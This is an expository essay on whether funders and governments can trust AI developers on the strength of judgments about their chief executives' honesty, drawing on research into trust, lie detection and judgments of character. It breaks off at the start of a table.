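# How Much Trust in AI Developers Can Rest on Judgments of Their Leaders' Character

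## What it means to trust an AI developer because of its leader

An AI developer is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds and controls the most capable AI systems. Developers depend heavily on outsiders. Investors and charitable foundations give them money, cloud companies supply computing power, business partners give the developers' models access to private data and working systems, and governments grant contracts and permits. These outsiders have only partial control over what the developer does next. A funder, for example, can read progress reports and perhaps appoint a director, but it cannot watch every internal test or know in advance what the developer will do if a safety promise conflicts with a product launch.

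People deciding whether to trust an AI developer often rely on their impression of the person in charge. They have met the chief executive, watched some interviews, or know a former colleague, and they come away with a sense that the leader is honest and will do the right thing. This is a personal judgment, meaning an opinion of someone's character formed from meeting, watching or knowing them, without a fixed procedure. How much trust it can justify depends partly on how well people judge honesty, which is an empirical question. It also depends on what the developer is being trusted to do, and on how much else has to be true before a leader's honesty protects anybody.

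### Trust in what?

The standard definition of trust in organisational research comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do some particular thing that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. *Can I Trust You?* (Marsh, Garg and colleagues, 2025) still gives accepted vulnerability and a positive expectation as the core of the most general definition.

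The clause about control matters because trust involves accepting some risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* opens with the point that nobody would need trust if some outside force guaranteed good conduct. Past a certain threshold, more monitoring means less trust. Mayer and his co-authors accordingly separate trust from cooperation. People can work with someone they distrust if a third party will punish cheating, if nothing important is at stake, or if the other side's interests coincide with their own. A government with inspectors inside a developer's laboratories, and the legal power to halt a release, could work with a chief executive it thought was a liar. Trust has to cover the risks that remain after such checks.

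Trusting someone is also different from being able to predict them. A leader who always puts growth first is predictable, but knowing this gives a funder no reason to accept being vulnerable to that leader's decisions.

Mayer and colleagues also point out that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete until somebody adds "to do what?" A foundation may trust a developer to spend a grant on the research it described. Trusting the same developer to report an alarming test result before a release is riskier, and trusting it to hold back a system worth billions is riskier still. In Mayer and colleagues' model, people take a risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive, so the same opinion of a leader can be enough to trust the developer with the grant but far from enough to trust it to hold back the system.

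That opinion depends on three perceived qualities. Ability is skill in a specific domain, so a brilliant machine-learning researcher may still be bad at running a security department. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit in it. Integrity, in the model, is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable.

Benevolence is an attachment to a particular party, so it needs careful handling when judging an AI developer's leader. A chief executive may be devoted to an early backer but indifferent to the public, who will bear much of the harm if a powerful system goes wrong. Mayer and colleagues describe a manager of doubtful integrity who lavishes resources on a favourite employee, even at other people's expense. The employee has good evidence that the manager likes them, but still has reason to wonder when the manager will betray them.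 A funder on warm terms with a founder is in much the same position.

Their definition of integrity has two parts, sticking to principles and having acceptable ones. Here, integrity means only the first: keeping one's word and following one's stated principles, even when doing so is against one's interests and no one is watching. A leader could have integrity in this sense while openly believing that developing AI as fast as possible is worth almost any risk. Someone who disagrees should refuse to back that leader, but their objection would be to the leader's principles, and skill in judging honesty would not settle it.

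The most common confusion is probably between integrity and competence. *Competence- and Integrity-Based Trust in Interorganizational Relationships* (Connelly, Crook and colleagues, 2015) describes a firm choosing between two manufacturers. One has a long record of delivering on time at low cost, but its leaders have been accused of being less than truthful with partners. The other has scrupulous leaders but has never made the product. Calling both "moderately trustworthy" would hide the difference between them. Similarly, a developer that ships excellent models on schedule has given strong evidence of competence, but very little evidence about whether it would disclose a flaw that nobody outside the company could find.

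People also weigh evidence of competence and integrity differently. They take one success as a sign of competence, since an incompetent firm could hardly have managed it, and they forgive occasional failures. But they take one lie as a sign of dishonesty and give little weight to one honest act, because dishonest people are honest much of the time.

Finally, trust depends partly on the person doing the trusting. Some people are generally more trusting than others, and before they know anything about the other party, their trust rests entirely on that disposition. Two investors can leave the same dinner with different degrees of confidence in the same founder, perhaps because one investor is more trusting in general.

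### From a leader's character to a developer's conduct

Suppose a funder concludes that a chief executive is honest and therefore worries less about the developer. Five things have to be true for this inference to work.

1. The leader has a lasting character.
2. That character shows in behaviour.
3. The judge reads the behaviour correctly.
4. The character holds under pressure.
5. The leader's character governs what the organisation does.

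Philosophers set a fairly high standard for lasting character. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* describes the relevant dispositions as stable, long-term and consistent across a wide range of conditions, so a person who is truthful with friends but regularly lies to parents and teachers does not have the virtue of honesty. By the same standard, a leader who is truthful with investors but regularly lies to regulators is not honest. Whether many people meet this standard has long been disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* recounts the "person-situation debate" among psychologists, which began in the late 1960s and 1970s, over whether traditional personality traits exist at all. The sceptics, called situationists, hold that most people have only local traits, so that someone might be strict about money and loose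 about deadlines. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* acknowledges that if situationism is right, there is little hope of judging general honesty accurately, because most people don't have it. A funder could still make some use of local traits, but only after watching the leader in the kind of situation that matters.

The funder also needs to be able to see the leader's character. Integrity is hard to observe because the acts that would best reveal it require sacrifice and happen when no one is watching. A funder mostly sees public behavior that takes little effort, such as a candid manner, a returned phone call, or a report delivered when promised. Strict controls weaken the evidence further, because good conduct under supervision may be mere compliance. Seemingly bad conduct can mislead too. Mayer and colleagues describe a manager who seems to go back on earlier decisions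 but is following orders from above. A chief executive with a forceful board might look equally inconsistent.

Reading the behaviour correctly is the step that psychologists can test most directly. It involves both catching a particular lie and estimating how honest someone generally is. A person might have either skill without the other.

It is hard to predict how a leader will act under pressure because the evidence nearly always comes from calmer times. A founder may have kept every promise while running a laboratory of thirty people with no product to sell, no rivals about to release something better, and no investors waiting for a return. That record is relevant evidence, but the funder is extrapolating from it, and has to extrapolate further the more the stakes exceed anything in the leader's past.

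Trusting a developer because of its leader also requires a step from the leader to the organisation, which is easy to overlook because people speak of companies and their chief executives almost interchangeably. Schilke and Lumineau (2023), in *How Organizational Is Interorganizational Trust?*, argue that trust between organisations can rest on individuals, on the organisation as a body, or, in most real cases, on a mixture of the two. Formal rules, incentives and a strong shared identity all reduce the role of individual discretion. Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone (1998) likewise treat trust in a person and trust in that person's firm as related but distinct. Schilke and Lumineau also give a warning relevant to funders: people tend to overestimate how much control one individual has, and when they do, their judgment of that individual is a poor guide to the organisation. The individual may also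 leave or be forced out, as OpenAI's chief executive briefly was in 2023.

Some leaders have real control over their company, through voting shares or personal authority, and in those cases it is much safer to infer how the company will behave from the leader's character. But character matters most when nobody can overrule or stop the leader, and misjudging it then does the most harm.

All five conditions have to hold together, so the probability that they do cannot be higher than the probability of the least likely one, and it is usually lower. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold 59% of the time. If four had a 95% chance and one had a 50% chance, the figure would be 41%, and making the four likely ones certain would raise it only to 50%. These figures are illustrations, because the conditions aren't really independent (a judge can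 hardly read a general trait correctly in someone who lacks one). The upper limit set by the least likely condition applies whether or not they are independent.

### Putting numbers on judgment

Research on judging people uses a few measures. The examples here are invented, except for the correlation between fathers' and sons' heights, which comes from data the statistician Karl Pearson published in 1896.

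| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | The share of judgments that turn out right | A judge hears 100 statements, half of them lies, and sorts 60 correctly: 60%, against 50% for a coin |
| Correlation (r) | How closely two quantities move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 | Fathers' and sons' heights correlate at .40 |
| Validity | The correlation between an assessment and what it should predict, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect) | Interview ratings correlate at .30 with later honesty at work: validity .30 |
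| Base rate | How common something is in a group before anyone examines an individual | 80 of 100 leaders keep costly promises: base rate 80% |
| Likelihood ratio | How many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false | 90% of honest leaders and 60% of dishonest ones make a good impression: 90/60 = 1.5 |

The percentage of statements a judge classifies correctly means little unless we know how many of the statements were true. If 90 out of 100 are true, a judge who believes all of them scores 90% without catching a single lie.

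People give dishonest acts more weight than honest ones, and the likelihood ratio shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose honest leaders keep an easy promise 98 times in 100 and dishonest leaders keep it 90 times in 100. A kept promise then favours honesty by 98 to 90, a ratio of about 1.1, which should barely change anyone's prior odds. A broken one favours dishonesty by 10 to 2, a ratio of 5.

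Correlation is harder to picture. To compute one, a researcher converts each score into its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), multiplies each person's two converted scores together, and averages the products. As Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, remark, the result does not correspond to anything a person can see or feel. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, supplied a translation. Pick two people at random. If a judge's ratings of honesty correlate at r with actual honesty, and both follow a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the chance that the higher-rated person really is the more honest is

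1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. The reasoning is geometric. Take the difference between the two people's ratings and the difference between their actual honesty. These differences also correlate at r. Rescale them so that the cloud of all possible pairs becomes circular, and the pairs in which both differences are positive fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). An equal wedge opposite holds the pairs in which both are negative. Those two wedges contain every case in which the judge has the order right, and dividing their combined angle by the full circle, 2π, gives the formula.

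With r = .12 the chance is about 54%, and with r = .42 about 64%. With Pearson's .40, the taller of two men has a 63% chance of having the taller son. *CL*, a teaching handout from East Carolina University, tabulates the rule. In its table, even a correlation of .80 puts one pair in five in the wrong order.

The figure is an average over all random pairs, so it understates the probability when two ratings are far apart. For people whose ratings differ by two standard deviations, r = .42 gives about 74% and r = .12 about 57%. A bigger limitation for a funder is that the rule estimates which of two people is more honest but doesn't establish whether either is honest enough. Liu and colleagues give a result closer to the funder's decision. They show that for a positive correlation, the same number is also the chance that someone rated above average is in fact above average, and their version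 allows a stricter cut-off than the average.

The correlation also weakens with each step from ratings to behaviour. Suppose ratings correlate at .42 with honesty as a trait, and the trait correlates at .50 with how leaders behave once keeping a promise is against their interests. If the ratings carry no other information about that behaviour, and the relations are linear, ratings correlate with behaviour at .21, the product of the two figures, and the 64% falls to 57%. If the leader's behaviour in turn correlates at .50 with the organisation's, it falls to 53% under the same assumptions.

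## How well people detect lies in conversation

A funder who meets the head of an AI developer hears claims about safety tests, finances and plans, and must decide which to believe. Psychologists have measured how well people do this since at least 1941. They have consistently found that people who watch or hear a stranger speak, with nothing else to go on, sort truths from lies correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

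### The standard experiment

Most of the experiments follow the same design. A researcher tells each participant, usually a student, to lie or tell the truth about something, such as their opinion of a film or whether they took part in a staged theft. The researcher records the statements. Other participants then watch or listen to the recordings and label each statement a truth or a lie, or rate its honesty on a scale.

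*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents reporting such experiments, in which 24,483 judges assessed statements by 4,435 speakers. In a typical experiment, 41 judges each assessed one 52-second statement from each of 16 speakers. The paper excluded studies in which the judges had training, already knew the speaker or could use aids such as a polygraph, so its figures describe how well people judge strangers unaided.

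Although judges averaged 54% overall, they correctly classified 61.34% of truths and only 47.55% of lies (the paper's summary gives 61% and 47%). They did worse than chance on lies because they called about 56% of all statements true. This tendency to believe statements whether or not they are true is called truth bias.

A score like 54% depends both on how well judges can tell truths from lies and on how readily they believe people. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") isolates the first of these. It is how much more honest truths seem to a judge than lies do, on average, in standard deviations. Bond and DePaulo found a mean d′ of .24. If apparent honesty follows a bell curve, a judge who heard one random truth and one random lie would find the truth more honest-sounding about 57% of the time.

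People detect lies better than chance, but usually not by much. More than three-quarters of the groups who gave true-or-false verdicts averaged above 50% accuracy, and Bond and DePaulo point out that the effect, measured against the spread among judges, is larger than most in social psychology. But fewer than one group in seven averaged above 60%.

### When people do better or worse

Bond and DePaulo also compared studies run under different conditions, and the averages barely moved.

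| Condition | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Video without sound | 50.5% |
| Sound only | 53.0% |
| Video with sound | 54.0% |
| Speakers with no special incentive to be believed | 53.4% |
| Speakers with an incentive to be believed | 53.9% |
| Judges watching the speaker talk to someone else | 54.1% |
| Judges talking to the speaker themselves | 52.3% |
| Non-expert judges | 53.3% |
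| Expert judges | 54.5% |

Seeing a speaker without hearing them is nearly useless for detecting lies. In experiments that compared media directly, judges who read only a transcript did better than judges who watched silent video, and not significantly worse than judges who had the sound or the full recording. A funder would probably lose very little ability to catch lies by reading an interview with a chief executive instead of watching it.

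The evidence is mixed on whether truths are easier to tell from lies when the speaker badly wants to be believed. Across twenty studies that varied motivation directly, judges did slightly better with motivated speakers. The comparison between studies shows no such advantage, but it does show that motivated speakers look less honest. Judges of silent video believed 54% of unmotivated speakers and 47% of motivated ones. Bond and DePaulo's explanation is that people imagine liars as anxious and guilt-ridden, and anyone afraid of being disbelieved fits that picture, whether or not they are lying.

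Meeting someone in person makes them more believable. Judges believed 65% of what speakers told them face to face, against 56% when they watched the speaker talk to somebody else. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two situations in controlled experiments. Bond and DePaulo think people are reluctant to conclude that the person in front of them is a liar. This is a problem for funders, who tend to ask for a meeting because they want to judge the person. Some familiarity with a speaker helps a little. In controlled comparisons, judges who had already seen the speaker were right 55.9% of the time, against 52.3% for those who hadn't, but judges also tended to give familiar speakers the benefit of the doubt.

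Professional experience improves accuracy very little. Bond and DePaulo's experts included police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors, and in the 19 studies that gave experts and non-experts the same statements, the experts did no better. Aamodt and Custer (2006) reached the same conclusion in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, using 108 studies with 16,537 participants. Professional lie-catchers were right 55.5% of the time on average, and other people 54.2%. Accuracy was not significantly related to experience, age, education, gender or confidence. A funder who feels sure about whether a founder is telling the truth therefore has no more reason to trust that judgment than a funder who feels unsure.

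A few people may be unusually good at detecting lies. *A Few Can Catch a Liar* reported high accuracy in two law-enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists, who judged videotapes of people lying or telling the truth about their opinions. But luck can also produce high scores. If 41 judges all had the same 54% chance of getting any statement right, and each assessed 16 statements, as in the typical experiment, an average of three would get at least 12 right, a score of 75% or better.

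Bond and DePaulo (2008), in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, looked for real differences in people's skill at detecting lies across 247 samples. Judges' scores varied no more than expected by chance, and the best scores were no better than a random process would produce. Judges differed more in how readily they believed people than in how well they detected lies. A few selected groups may still have real skill, but they would need to score high over many statements, on more than one occasion, to be distinguished from lucky guessers. Hardly anyone who decides whether to trust a developer has taken such a test.

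### Why accuracy is so low

The older explanation for why people detect lies poorly is that they look for the wrong signs. When researchers asked people in 58 countries how they could tell that someone was lying, avoiding eye contact was the most common answer in 51. Yet liars avoid eye contact about as often as anybody else. If mistaken beliefs like this were the main problem, teaching people the right signs would make them much better at detecting lies.

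In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested and rejected this explanation. They collected studies that measured how speakers behaved and whether judges thought they were lying. From these, rather than from what people said they looked for, they worked out which behaviours went with being judged a liar. Eye contact had little influence (a correlation of −.15). Speakers seemed deceptive mainly when they came across as incompetent or ambivalent, or told an implausible story with few details.

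Many of these signs do accompany lying, but only weakly. Across 57 behaviours, those that most swayed judges tended to be those most closely related to actual lying (r = .59), and the correlation was higher in studies that measured both relationships (r = .72). Hartwig and Bond found no behaviour that judges took as a sign of lying when it indicated honesty, or the reverse. Judges did read too much into weak signs. The average behaviour correlated at .09 with lying and at .25 with being judged a liar.

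To find out where accuracy is lost, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, a method the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for studying how people infer something they can't see from cues that they can. It breaks accuracy into three factors:

accuracy = (how well cues predict lying) × (how well cues predict judges' verdicts) × (how closely the two sets of predictions match)

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

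Accuracy here is the correlation between judges' verdicts and the truth. A statistical formula using the speaker's behaviour predicts lying rather poorly, at .36. A similar formula predicts the judges' verdicts better, at .63, though judges are not perfectly consistent. The two formulas' predictions correlate at .93, so judges are using roughly the right cues.

Hartwig and Bond had to infer the .93 from the other numbers by assuming that the two formulas' errors are unrelated. If the errors are as closely related as they are in other fields, the figure would be between .73 and .86, and the .36 would still be the lowest.

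As a rough estimate from the equation, better knowledge of the cues could raise accuracy only from .21 to .23, even if the match became perfect, with nothing else changed. In other fields where researchers have used the lens model, cues predict the truth at .80 on average. If cues predicted lying that well, the same judges would reach .47 without knowing any more about them.

Apparent competence is a cue that poses a particular problem for funders. Speakers who seemed competent were much less likely to be judged liars (r = −.59), but how competent they seemed had almost no relation to whether they were lying (r = −.02). The second figure is imprecise because it comes from only three studies with a total of 90 speakers. Still, the two correlations suggest that people confuse competence with integrity even when they are trying to judge only whether a statement is true. A chief executive who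 explains a safety plan fluently may seem more honest as a result, with little justification.

Weak cues on average could mean that every liar shows slight signs of lying or that a few show obvious ones. Levine argues in *Deception and Deception Detection* that a small proportion of people are terrible liars and most of the rest are good at it. The 2006 figures are compatible with this. If one lie in seven were obvious and judges couldn't tell the others from truths at all, they would believe 61% of truths and about 53% of lies, almost exactly as they did. Levine also finds that some people seem more honest than others, largely regardless of whether they are. A funder who relies on demeanour would then catch the occasional terrible liar but otherwise mostly reward people for seeming honest.

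### The presumption of honesty

Judges in an experiment know that some of the statements are lies, but in ordinary conversation people rarely consider the possibility. Levine's truth-default theory holds that people presume honesty until something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie or a fact that doesn't fit. This is usually sensible, because most people tell the truth most of the time, a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, and conversation would be very slow if everyone checked everything. But Levine argues in *Automated Trust* (2026) that without a trigger people don't think about whether a statement is true at all, which leaves them open to being misled.

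The psychologist Street disputes that people believe others by default. In Street's view, people with only weak cues make an informed guess based on the situation, and they usually guess "true" because most statements are true. The two accounts differ most when lies are common. Street would expect people to start guessing "lie", while under truth-default theory they would keep believing what they hear until something made them suspicious.

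Being more suspicious wouldn't help much by itself. In Bond and DePaulo's data, groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −.53).

Truth bias also makes the 54% figure harder to apply outside the laboratory. Of the 384 groups of judges in the 2006 meta-analysis, 343 heard equal numbers of truths and lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses the 2006 data from the standpoint of truth-default theory and takes up the implications of this even split. The "veracity effect" of the title is the finding that people judge truths more accurately than lies. In 2001 Park and Levine turned this finding into a simple formula for how overall accuracy changes with the share of true statements:

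overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

By Bond and DePaulo's figures, judges are right 54% of the time when half the statements are lies, 60% when one in ten is a lie, and 49% when nine in ten are. The judges are equally skilled in all three cases.

The even split also makes accusations look more reliable than they would be in most conversations. Suppose judges with the 2006 error rates hear 1,000 statements, of which 100 are lies. They will correctly identify about 48 of the lies but also mistake about 348 truths for lies, so only 12% of their accusations will be right. With equal numbers of truths and lies, 55% would be. This calculation exaggerates how often people make false accusations in everyday life, because the experiments force judges to give a verdict on every statement. People who aren't prompted to look for lies probably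 make fewer accusations and miss more lies than the judges did.

### Are laboratory lies too easy to tell?

Critics have long argued that these experiments underestimate how well people detect lies. A student who lies about a film has little to lose, and nobody checks the story. A chief executive who lies to a government about a safety test could lose their job or face prosecution, so we might expect them to show the strain.

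Researchers have studied murderers' lies, lies to lovers and lies during criminal interrogations. Bond and DePaulo report that people judge high-stakes lies, like other lies, with accuracy within a few points of 50%, so the complaint that the lies studied are trivial has not held up well. High stakes make truthful people nervous too, so nervousness is poor evidence of lying. Bond and DePaulo also describe critics repeatedly finding a flaw in the usual method, correcting it and announcing a better result. None of these corrections has produced accuracy of much practical use. The occasional accuracy of 70% comes from tests with few statements, where luck has the most influence.

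The complaint that nobody checks the story is much stronger. Bond and DePaulo acknowledge that judges had to decide on the spot, without being able to gather more information or knowing what the speaker stood to gain. The experimenters also made everyone lie, including people who would normally refuse, so judges could not use the fact that some people lie more than others. Hartwig and Bond add that most laboratory liars ran no risk of being questioned on the details or contradicted by outside evidence.

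In a 2002 study that Levine co-wrote, people described how they had discovered lies told to them in everyday life. They seldom mentioned how the liar had behaved at the time. Usually they had come across physical evidence, heard from someone else or received a confession, often days, weeks or months later. The laboratory figures are therefore a poor guide to how many lies people eventually uncover, but they remain a fair estimate of how many they can catch by watching and listening.

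### Training and questioning

Levine (2018) describes an industry of courses and talks that promise to teach people the secret signs of lying. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies and found a modest benefit, with trained judges scoring about a third of a standard deviation higher than untrained ones. On a test with 16 statements, where chance alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, that would be a gain of roughly four points, say from 54% to 58%.

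Training in lie detection helped most when it covered the content of what speakers say. Training in body language and tone of voice had only small effects, as did telling people whether their judgments had been right. Training made people better at identifying lies but hardly any better at identifying truths. When it taught them to look for signs of truth instead, they improved mainly at identifying truths.

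Training people to spot "micro-expressions", fleeting facial movements that supposedly reveal concealed emotion, did even less. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 participants to this training, a bogus course or no training. Those trained to spot micro-expressions did not outperform the others. Hartwig and Bond describe an earlier experiment in which training in real cues and training in made-up ones both improved accuracy slightly. Some of the benefit of training may come from making people try harder.

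What people say is more useful than their body language for detecting lies, but even the best verbal cue is limited. *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) reports that the most informative of the commonly studied verbal cues is the total amount of detail, with truth tellers scoring about .55 standard deviations higher than liars. If the amount of detail follows a bell curve in both groups, a random truth teller gives more detail than a random liar about 65% of the time. The paper also reports that practitioners often say they can't use this cue.

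Seeing a speaker answer ordinary questions can make people more likely to believe the answers without making them any better at judging them. Levine calls this the probing effect. To improve lie detection, questions have to give a liar the chance to say something that the listener can show to be false.

Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues staged a theft in a 2005 experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe. Every participant touched a briefcase, but only the liars stole a wallet from it. The interviewer knew that the participants' fingerprints were on the briefcase. When the interviewer revealed this at the start, both guilty and innocent participants could explain it plausibly, for example by saying they had moved the briefcase while looking for something, and observers couldn't tell them apart. In other interviews, the interviewer kept the fingerprints secret and asked whether the person had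 seen or touched a briefcase. Liars often denied having been near it, which the interviewer knew was false.

In a follow-up, *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006), Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues trained half of a group of 82 police trainees to question suspects in this way. Each trainee interviewed one suspect in a staged crime. The trained interviewers judged 85% of their suspects correctly, and the untrained ones 56%. This improvement is several times what ordinary training achieves, but its true size is uncertain because it comes from one experiment with 41 judgments in each group. The interviewers also had the advantage of reliable evidence about every suspect.

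The improvement came mainly from checking statements against the evidence. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when trained interviewers questioned them, and those interviewers knew to look for contradictions. In the briefcase experiment, too, observers could see the suspects' demeanour in both kinds of interview, but they could not tell liars from truth tellers when the suspects knew about the fingerprints in advance. Interviewers can also make lies easier to detect without evidence, for example by asking people to tell their story in reverse order, which is harder for someone who is making it up. Hartwig and Bond report that this made judges more accurate, but a funder is unlikely to ask a chief executive to do it.

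Withholding evidence is easier in a business meeting. Suppose a funder has seen an internal document showing that a developer's model failed an important safety test. If the funder mentions the document first, the chief executive can think of an explanation that fits it. If the funder first asks how the tests went and which ones caused problems, an honest and well-informed chief executive will probably mention the failure, while a dishonest one may deny it. A false answer wouldn't prove dishonesty, because the chief executive might not have heard about the result or might have misunderstood the question. A funder who knows only what the developer has chosen to disclose can't use this method.

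## How well people judge honesty as a lasting trait

Catching a lie means judging one statement, but a funder who plans to back an AI developer for years usually wants to know whether its chief executive is an honest person. People who are poor at catching lies might still judge character fairly well, because they can draw on years of someone's conduct as well as on how that person looks and sounds while answering a question.

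Psychologists test judgments of honesty in three ways. They measure how closely two people judging the same person agree (interrater reliability), how well people's ratings of their own honesty correlate with someone else's ratings of them (self-other agreement), and whether a judge's rating predicts the person's later behaviour. The third test is the most convincing, but researchers use it least, probably because they seldom get to watch people choose between honesty and profit.

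### Why honesty is hard to see

*An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) presents the largest body of evidence, organised around a model that the psychologist David Funder published in 1995. In Funder's model, a judge forms an accurate view of a trait only if the person does something relevant to the trait and the judge is in a position to see it, notices it, and interprets it correctly.

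An observer can complete all four steps in one dinner when judging whether a founder is talkative, but probably not when judging whether the founder is honest, because of what honesty involves. Psychologists often measure honesty as Honesty-Humility, one of six traits in the HEXACO model of personality, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating* quotes Ashton and Lee, who developed the model, as defining the trait partly as cooperating with others "even when one might exploit them without suffering retaliation". By that definition, the most relevant behaviour occurs when someone could gain by cheating and nobody would find out.

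Judgments of honesty therefore tend to fail at Funder's first two steps, because the behaviour outsiders can see seldom shows whether a leader is honest. They mostly have to rely on exceptions, such as a document that surfaces later, a former colleague's account, or a time when the leader wrongly believed that nobody would check.

Funder also expected people to judge some traits better than others. Sociability is easy to see because it consists largely of outward behaviour, whereas anxiety consists largely of private feelings. Some traits are also more "evaluative", meaning that people strongly approve of those who have them, which gives anyone who lacks them a reason to pretend. Honesty is about as evaluative as a trait can be, and the most telling part of it can't be seen. Unusually good judges are also hard to find. Connelly and Ones report that researchers have struggled even to measure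 who is one.

### Faces and voices

People judging someone they don't know at all have only appearance to go on. Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, combined the research on faces in two meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies). Across faces, how trustworthy people looked correlated at .14 with how trustworthy they were, which means that the more trustworthy-looking of two people is actually more trustworthy about 54% of the time. Across perceivers, the effect was .27, but this figure concerns whether perceivers beat chance, and they can do so consistently by a very small margin. Perceivers were worse at judging honesty and financial reciprocity than at judging aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness. Foo and colleagues consider the accuracy too modest to be of practical use.

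Even this modest accuracy may be an overestimate. In *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) point out that many of the positive findings came from the same set of photographs, and that some studies deliberately reused the faces earlier participants had judged most accurately. The details also conflicted. One team found accuracy only for men, in photographs that included hair, while another found more accuracy for women, and only after cropping the hair out.

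Jaeger and colleagues ran a stricter test using a trust game, in which one player decides whether to send money to another. The experimenter triples any money sent, and the recipient chooses how much to give back. The researchers showed 131 students photographs of 31 recipients and asked them to decide whether to send each one 10 Swiss francs. The recipients had already chosen what they would return, with real money at stake. The students' decisions were unrelated to how much the recipients gave back. In a second study, 266 students tried to predict the recipients' behaviour, with payment for accuracy, and they also failed.

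People still decide whom to trust partly by their faces. In *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* (2012), Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues found that investors who had only a face to go on gave 42% more money to trustworthy-looking players than to others. When investors also had information about past behaviour, the difference fell to 6%. A funder who knows a leader's track record would presumably be less swayed by the leader's looks, though perhaps still influenced by them.

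Voices seem to be no better a guide. In *The Accuracy of Trustworthiness Perceptions from Male Voices*, Schild had 95 listeners judge how trustworthy 181 male speakers sounded. Their judgments were unrelated to the speakers' Honesty-Humility.

Some experiments find that people can predict cooperation from a glimpse, but they may not be doing so by reading individuals. Schniter and Shields (2024), in *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, filmed students for a few seconds just before they chose whether to cooperate with a partner for money. People around the world then guessed what the students had done. Those who saw a photograph did better than chance, but those who saw the video did no better than the photograph group, and neither group outperformed people who knew only the student's gender. Much of this apparent insight into strangers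 could therefore come from a roughly correct belief about how often men and women cooperate.

### Short meetings and repeated dealings

Siuda (2021) reviewed the evidence on whether people can tell who is trustworthy in *Essays on Interpersonal Trust and Trustworthiness Detection*. The review was published the next year as *Do We Know Whom to Trust?* The findings were mixed overall. There was little evidence that people could judge accurately from neutral photographs, but they seemed to do better when they had interacted with the person or seen something that resembled a face-to-face meeting.

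The best evidence on short meetings comes from *We can see inside*, by Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, which combines six studies built around the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the 1993 version by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, two cooperators earned $2 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a lone defector earned $3 while the cooperator got nothing. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does, but both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

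The participants talked in groups of two to four for 10 to 30 minutes, knowing they would then play the game. Afterward, they chose whether to cooperate or defect and predicted what their partners would choose. Anyone planning to defect had a reason to seem cooperative, so these studies are more relevant to a funder than studies of people with nothing to hide.

Across the six studies, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner did cooperate as when the partner defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). For example, if players expected cooperation from 70% of defectors, they would have expected it from about 84% of cooperators. At that odds ratio, a judge who leaned towards neither answer would be right about 60% of the time, somewhat better than the 54% typical of lie detection. As in lie detection, players tended to think well of people, and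 they predicted more cooperation than they got.

The 60% is uncertain because the studies' results varied more than chance would explain. In one, players did no better than guessing, and in another the odds ratio was 4. Sparks and colleagues also left out players who had openly promised to defect. Their partners always believed them, so including them would have made people look more accurate.

Accuracy may also depend on the players knowing that a game is coming. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) studied conversations held before anybody had mentioned a game, and found that people could not pick out the defectors. A meeting about a grant falls somewhere between these experiments. Both sides know that money is at stake, but the decisions that matter most to the funder may be years away, and the chief executive may not have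 thought about them yet. The players in the Prisoner's Dilemma studies only had to detect an intention that their partner would act on within minutes.

People can learn from how a partner behaves over repeated dealings. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (2026) combined 68 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, in which people played the trust game repeatedly with the same partner. How often the partner returned the money had by far the greatest influence on how participants' trust developed. What participants heard about the partner beforehand could also affect their learning, but only if it concerned the partner's morality or trustworthiness. In studies that varied whether the partner belonged to the participant's own group, participants learned from the partner's conduct either way.

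So people do update their trust in response to evidence, mostly the right kind. But they learn only how a partner behaves in one game at one level of stakes, and a partner who always returns ten francs might not return ten million.

### What closeness adds

Connelly and Ones combined ratings of 44,178 people from 263 samples to see how accuracy grows with acquaintance. The ratings covered five broad traits, but not honesty. The closest to it are Agreeableness, a tendency to be kind and cooperative, and Conscientiousness, a tendency to be organised and dependable. The table gives the self-other agreement for a single judge, corrected for day-to-day variation in people's ratings.

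| Who rates the person | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness |
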